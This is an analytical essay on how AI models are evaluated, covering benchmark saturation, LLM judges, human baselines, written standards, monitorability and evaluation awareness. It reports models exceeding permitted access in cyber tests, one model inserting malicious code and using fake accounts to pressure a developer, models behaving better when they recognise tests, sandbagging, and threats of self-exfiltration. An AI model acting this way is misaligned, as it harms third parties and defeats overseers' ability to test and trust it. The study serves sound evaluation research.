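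Most groups also had only two to four scores. The "top performer" level comes from one leading player's score on a test of identifying where a photo was taken, and one gold medallist's score on a set of mathematics problems. The medallist's score covered problems of every difficulty, but the lab compared it with models' scores on only the hardest ones. One of the two scores for the expert committee is the combined result of all the teams at the MIT mathematics competition. The other is how often experts agreed with each other on a finance benchmark, which doesn't measure how often they were right.

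The lab predicted that models would reach the top performers' level in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That interval is very narrow for a threshold that depends on two scores. The lab calls for more human data and says that matching experts on these tests doesn't mean a model can replace them at work.

### When a test stops separating models

The IRT formula also shows why a test becomes less useful as models improve. An extra unit of ability can raise a score from 50% to 73% around the middle of the scale, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% for a much stronger model.

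*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores can't reliably distinguish the top models and are close to the maximum the benchmark seems to allow. The definition doesn't use a human baseline, because models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from each other. If the top models have similar scores well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated and may become useful again when a new kind of model arrives.

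To measure saturation, they compare the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$\text{index}=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right],\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}$$

Here SE is the estimated random error in the gap, and $n$ is the number of questions. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the error. On a 400-question test, top scores of 95% and 93% give an index of 0.93.

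Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions.

The count of 29 depends on how the index treats large tests. An ordinary standard error divides the variance by the number of questions, $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divide it by $\sqrt{n}$ to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. A test with 10,000 questions and top scores of 95% and 93% therefore has an index of 0.70 and counts as saturated, although the gap is about six ordinary standard errors and almost certainly real. Using $n$ instead left the benchmarks in nearly the same order but moved 82% of them to a different one of the five categories.

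Developers usually respond to saturation by writing a harder test. But IRT can't say how difficult a question is until some models have answered it correctly. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes calculating the difficulty from the question itself. His test asks models to continue sequences such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The rule here is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and the difficulty in bits is

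$$-\log_2 p+\log_2 \tau$$

where $p$ is the probability that a small language model gives to the wording of the rule after seeing the sequence, and $\tau$ is the number of steps the model takes to apply it. A rule with a probability of one in a billion that takes about 1,000 steps has a difficulty of roughly 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of searching for the rule.

Twelve models generally did worse on sequences with more bits (rank correlation −0.79), and the test includes sequences that none of them could solve. The scale depends on the choice of small language model, but not on how well people or leading models do. It overstates the difficulty if a simpler rule exists that nobody has noticed, and it covers only problems of finding a hidden pattern.

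### Learning from correct answers

Models that all get a question right may still solve it in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts, the full records of how models reached their answers, can reveal differences that the scores no longer show.

The researchers recreated saturation using older models. They grouped models by release date into half-year periods and used each period's models as references for judging the next period's. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The researchers used the remaining, harder questions only to measure each new model's true ability with item response theory (IRT). The task was to predict that ability from transcripts of the saturated questions that the new model had answered correctly.

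In the most successful method, pairwise judging, an LLM judge read two correct transcripts and said which came from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders, to limit any preference for the transcript it read first. The researchers then worked out how strongly the judge's choices reflected ability by having it compare reference models with each other. If the judge prefers a new model to a reference model with odds $o$, the new model's estimated ability is

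$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\ln o}{k}$$

where $k$ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in ability. A judge with a sensitivity of 1 who prefers the new model three times out of four puts it 1.1 units above the reference. The final estimate combines many such comparisons.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only scores. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 units instead of 1.2.

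| Domain | Error using scores only | Error with pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Programming | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |

The baseline was easy to beat. Every new model had a perfect score on the saturated questions it was judged on, so the baseline gave each one the average ability of the previous half-year's models. A forecast that allowed for the usual rate of progress would probably have done better. But pairwise judging did extract information that three other ways of using the same transcripts missed: scoring one transcript at a time, analysing features such as length and word choice, and turning the text into numbers with another language model. Those methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01. When each domain was tested separately, the advantage of pairwise judging was statistically significant only in programming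 and cybersecurity.

Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning. Hiding it raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in programming and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. This is a practical problem because companies often hide the reasoning of their leading models. But even when the researchers hid every model's reasoning, pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models they tested on programming, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

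The method failed on a new kind of model, trained to reason at length before answering. Developers released many of these in early 2025, when ability was rising fastest. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The squared error for these five was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judges reduced the error only to 3.37, so the extra text was not the only cause. An evaluator who relied on this method to decide whether a model needed stronger safeguards would have underestimated the need for them.

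An example in the study suggests a reason for caution even when the method succeeds. Two models correctly answered a physics question, and the judge preferred the one with the longer derivation. That model was the more capable one, but its derivation contained an error that the judge missed. The judge seems to have responded to the presence of a derivation rather than its quality. If developers trained models on such comparisons, the models could learn to impress the judge, as they did with human raters.

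### Better than other models or good enough

Researchers now use IRT for safety tests too. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the chance of a correct answer in the formula with the chance of a safe response, and calls $\theta$ the model's "latent safety ability". *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such analysis, covering 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three separate factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. A single safety ranking would mix these, so a model could rise in it by refusing more requests while becoming less truthful.

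For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score. The method could also detect simple forms of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Both results help in comparing models and noticing when one changes.

Rankings don't show whether any of the models is safe enough to release. Suppose the best model complies with one harmful request in 100 and the second best with one in 50. If people send a million such requests, the best model will comply with 10,000 of them. That might be acceptable for requests to write insults but not for requests to help make a weapon, and the ranking is the same in both cases.

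Comparisons between models also miss faults that all the models share. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attack on KataGo also worked against several other top Go programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. Games among those programs would have produced sensible ratings without revealing the weakness. Similarly, if every chatbot flatters its users, the one ranked best for flattering least may still flatter far too much.

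The problem can grow over time if each new model is compared only with the one before. Suppose each version misleads users slightly more often than the last but writes more convincingly, and an LLM judge from the same family prefers it 60% of the time. Each version's Elo rating would then be about 70 points higher than the last. Keeping old models and a fixed set of questions in the comparison would help, but only if some of the questions test for misleading answers and the grader can recognise them.

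## What alignment is measured against

A ranking can show which model misleads its users least, but an evaluator needs a standard to judge whether that model still misleads them too often. Human behaviour, the obvious standard, works badly here because people lie, flatter and make mistakes at rates that depend on the job and on who is watching, so no particular rate counts as the human level of good behaviour.

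### No worse than people

Suppose a professional adviser misleads a client in one in 100 conversations, and we are comparing two models that each hold a billion conversations a day.

| | Chance of misleading | Conversations a day | Misleading conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Model no worse than the adviser | 1 in 100 | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Model 100 times better | 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion | 100,000 |

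High volume alone doesn't make the human standard too lax, even though it produces the alarming numbers in the last column. If people would otherwise have taken the same billion questions to human advisers, 10 million of those conversations would have misled them, and the better model would have prevented 99% of that harm.

A model's mistakes are less varied than people's. Say one doctor in 100 misremembers the safe dose of a drug. A patient who asks a second doctor will almost certainly get the right dose. If a model has the dose wrong, everyone who asks about that drug may get the same wrong answer, and asking again won't help. The model and the doctors could still have the same overall error rate.

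Rare, serious misconduct is a harder case. Suppose an employee has a one-in-a-million chance of sabotaging their employer on any working day. Over a career of 10,000 days, the chance is about 1%. Employers can tolerate that risk because they have audits and courts, and because one person can do only limited damage before somebody notices. A company that runs a million AI agents a day, each with the same daily chance of sabotage, should expect an average of one act of sabotage every day.

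Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth later. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. A model's rate of such incidents depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity, and nobody has a good figure for how often people do such things.

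The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident with Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access during a hacking challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

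| What counts as an opportunity | Transcripts or runs | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any transcript Anthropic searched | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Cybersecurity tests in the first scan | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's runs with Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The bottom row involves a different model and test, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. But the top three rows describe nearly the same events, and their rates vary by a factor of more than 2,000. Someone could make Claude appear to break into computers less often than people do by choosing the top row, or more often by choosing the bottom one.

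For some behaviour, the human rate is the wrong target. Developers want a model to accept being switched off, but nobody blames a person for resisting death. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, considers whether a model might copy itself out of the company's control or poison the training data of its successors. Employees can't copy themselves, so there is no human rate for the first of these behaviours.

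### Flattery in models and people

Flattery is easier to compare, because people and models can answer the same request. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) compares their replies for social sycophancy, which it defines using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", a person's desired self-image. A reply is socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, either by affirming misguided actions or by avoiding a correction the user needs.

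One study compared eight models with people on requests for personal advice that had no clear right answer. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%. The study also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault, the models still approved of the writer's behaviour in 42% of cases on average.

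The models and the people answered the same requests, so the 54-point gap in validation can't be due to users who all needed comforting. People gave advice without validation most of the time.

The human rate of 22% may not be the right amount of validation. Strangers answering a written question probably offer less validation than a friend would and more than a judge would. Even if the people in the study got the total right, a model could match it and validate the wrong users. Suppose 22 of 100 requests call for validation. A model that validates 22 of the other 78 matches the human rate exactly but gets 44 requests wrong. If it instead validated the right 22 and 10 others, its rate would be 32%, but it would get only 10 wrong.

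A lower sycophancy score is not always better. *FIGS* (2026), a later test of sycophancy, argues that the scorers in *ELEPHANT* count warmth as a fault whether or not it is appropriate. *FIGS* tested deliberately cold replies written to minimise the scores. These passed the older test, but most failed a separate check of whether the reply gave as much validation as the situation deserved. Another fault was that the framing score was high even for replies that reached the correct conclusion. Training a model to push all these scores towards zero could make it colder than people and no more honest.

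The Reddit verdicts depend on values that people disagree about, and the Reddit users had heard only one side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes moral sycophancy as taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is. An evaluator can test for this without a human verdict by presenting the same quarrel from both points of view. If the model assures each party that the other was wrong, it has flattered at least one of them.

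The paper also points out that companies commonly tune their consumer apps for warmth and rapport. Researchers often test models through a programming interface instead, so the rate they measure may differ from the rate users encounter.

### Written standards

A written standard doesn't depend on how people behave on average. If the rule is that a model must not deceive its users, the target is zero deception, however often people deceive each other. The target also stays the same when models become more capable than the people who set it. Because the rule is public, outsiders can object to it, which they can't do with raters' private instincts.

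OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a prominent example. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent, the foundation, means that a model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of what they value. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases that instructions don't cover.

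An evaluator can turn values into a score by writing a rubric for each test case. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder before a deadline. The rubric might cover whether the agent deleted only what the user wanted deleted, admitted leaving part of the job undone, and checked before doing anything irreversible. A person or an LLM judge then marks each item.

Broad values cover situations that nobody foresaw, but they are harder to grade than narrow rules. A grader can check a log to see whether an agent asked before deleting more than ten files, but judging whether it respected human agency takes interpretation, so more of the score depends on the grader. Even with the nine fairly specific requirements that Huang and colleagues used, the measured rate of violations depended heavily on which model did the grading.

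Who interprets the standard matters most in cases that its writers can't follow. For example, a power company might ask a model to rewrite the software that balances its grid, and get a cheaper design that none of its engineers understand. The company presumably wanted to be able to repair its own grid as well as save money, but it asked only for savings because no human contractor had ever offered it a design it couldn't repair.

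OpenAI's staff couldn't tell from the spec alone whether installing the new software serves the company's intent, because that depends on what the design would do in a crisis. They could ask the model to explain the design, but they would be weak judges of a persuasive explanation. They could have another model apply the spec, but then the models would be deciding what it means in exactly the cases where people can't check them. Or they could forbid any design that people don't understand, which would be a clear rule but would mean giving up a lot.

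Anthropic has tried to define misalignment while acknowledging that no one can measure it yet. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the definition, which treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and if "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the constitution, Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec.

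This definition still measures the model against a human, but an imaginary one. No evaluator can recruit someone who fully understands what a frontier model is doing, and Anthropic acknowledges that the necessary tools may not exist. Mowshowitz likes the definition but would add that the person must find the computation unacceptable on reflection, since in some situations every available option breaks a rule.

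The companies that write these standards also sell the models. Mowshowitz expects a developer whose model crosses a risk threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. A developer could revise a behavioural standard just as easily. An evaluator should therefore commit to one version of the standard before the test and, if the standard later changes, report results under both versions.

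### Effects on the people who use it

Evaluators could also judge a model by how it affects its users. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit et al.) objects to the field's focus on beating people and proposes measuring how well people and AI work together. The measures would include the quality and speed of the work, how much the user learns, whether the user relies on the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, and whether the user still feels in control.

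Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real software problems. Some participants would work alone and others with an AI, either live or by taking turns, and the AI would also work alone. Participants would solve a separate set of problems without help before and after, to show whether working with the AI had improved or weakened their own skills. An ordinary coding benchmark can't detect this, or a problem they take from a 2021 study, in which making an AI more accurate could make the team perform worse because people found it harder to predict when a complex model would fail.

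Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* calls such tests centaur evaluations and gives them a simple formula:

$$Y=f(K,L)$$

$Y$ is the team's performance, $K$ is the computing budget and $L$ is the number of minutes of human time. The evaluator reports the performance of the person alone, $f(0,L)$, the AI alone, $f(K,0)$, and the team, $f(K,L)$. The lab also recommends reporting $\partial f/\partial L$, the improvement from one more minute of human time. The lab is still preparing its own evaluations, so the numbers in this table are invented.

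| | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Team's lead over the person | Team's lead over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 60 | 55 | 75 | +15 | +20 |
| Stronger AI | 60 | 95 | 94 | +34 | −1 |

The person gains a lot from the stronger AI, which gains nothing in return. This fits the review of 106 experiments mentioned earlier. A company that used the formula to set its budget would then set $L$ to zero and remove the person, which is what Kulveit and colleagues want to prevent. They answer six objections to their proposal, mostly about cost and measurement, but not this one.

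I expect the part of the proposal about the user to still apply, because it doesn't require the team to outperform the AI. Where an AI decides and a person supervises, Kulveit and colleagues would measure how long the supervisor stays attentive and how many errors they catch. An evaluator could plant a harmful action in one task out of 50 and record how often the supervisor stops it. If the supervisor stops 80% of these actions with the old model but only 30% with a new one, their control has weakened, even if the work has improved.

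But effects on people also have to be judged against a standard. Calculators have probably made people worse at long division, and few people mind. Someone has to decide which skills users should keep, and that decision would be another written standard. The tests also need real participants. Kulveit and colleagues would use simulated users only for early screening, because simulated users tend to lack human tiredness and bias, and earlier experiments showed that they are also too knowledgeable.

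### Evidence from inside the model

All these standards judge a model's behavior, which can't show whether it means well. Evaluators have partly relied on the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent and found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

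Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity directly. Their best case so far involves Claude Sonnet 4.5 and is described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. The researchers then identified a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

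Comparing the model with people could not have revealed this, because a score of 0% would have beaten any human baseline. The 8% is still not the true rate, and there is no ground truth to compare it with. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness, which suggests the real figure is higher, but altering a model's internal activity could also cause misbehaviour that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

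Anthropic's interpretability team is cautious about how much such evidence can show. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that the team had moved from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely, which had proved difficult, to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are proving more tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

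A translation of a model's internal states into words can read well and be wrong, as can the model's own explanation. Researchers can test translation tools on models with planted flaws, but they then have to assume that flaws nobody planted look similar inside the model. Even with a perfect translation, evaluators would still need a standard. If the translation showed that a model had considered breaking a rule to protect a user, someone would have to decide whether that was misaligned.

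### When the model recognises the test

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Let $q$ be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, $a$ its failure rate in those cases, and $u$ its failure rate in the rest. Its overall failure rate is

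$$r=q\,a+(1-q)\,u$$

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If $q$ is 96%, the evaluator measures a failure rate of 0.2%. If real users' requests make the model suspect a test only 10% of the time, the failure rate in use is 4.5%, more than 22 times as high.

The 96% also shrinks the useful sample. An evaluator who runs 1,000 cases and sees no failures would normally conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in all but 40 of those cases, the upper limit on its failure rate when it suspects nothing is about 7% at the same confidence. This limit assumes that the 40 cases are typical, but they may have been the ones that looked least like an alignment test.

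A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on that thought. Anthropic has used readings of models' internal activity to look for cases where it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The system card gives little idea of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the results for it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. This is a sensible standard, but these figures can't show that Claude has met it.

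Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised one. In the incident at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real developer's software and used fake accounts to press the developer to approve it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

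Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought that nothing was real. That seems right to me, given how poor the model's reasons were. An agent that can convince itself that its victims are imaginary is also dangerous outside a test.

Newer models have behaved better in these tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or better recognition of tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More tests of the same kind won't settle the disagreement if the model suspects that nearly all of them are tests. Records of real use help more. In March, METR (2026) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident.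 This is good evidence against frequent, visible misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against misbehaviour that is rare or well hidden.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty while models are too weak to do serious harm. In its August risk report, Anthropic divided the risk from misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects behaviour in general, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each kind $i$, it multiplied three factors:

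$$\text{risk}=\sum_i P_i\,H_i\,U_i$$

$P$ is the probability that the misalignment exists, $H$ is the harm expected from it, and $U$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic made a qualitative argument for each factor and concluded that the overall risk was low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public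 evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Limited ability is a good reason to call a model safe today, but it will stop being one as models become more capable. Suppose a weak model has a 10% chance of hidden misalignment and, if misaligned, a 1% chance of getting past safeguards and causing 1 unit of harm. Its expected harm is 0.001 units. A later model is also 10% likely to be misaligned, but if it is, it has a 20% chance of getting past safeguards and causing 100 units of harm. Its expected harm is 2 units, which is 2,000 times as high, even though it is no more likely to be misaligned. To keep expected harm at its old level, the developer would have to reduce the chance of misalignment from 10% to 0.005% and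 show that it had done so.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model's abilities are limited. METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Mythos 5 before the model's release in June, and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on having seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices about what to measure, and partly on the general trend and a little extra information from Anthropic.

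In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. These models included one that Anthropic described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and kept for internal use.

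Capability affects the other parts of the argument too. Anthropic's first claim was that its models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, or the ability to pursue an aim without anyone noticing. Its evidence included the fact that they reasoned poorly without writing down the steps. Mowshowitz notes that, by Anthropic's account, many of its other claims would fail if the first were false. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.
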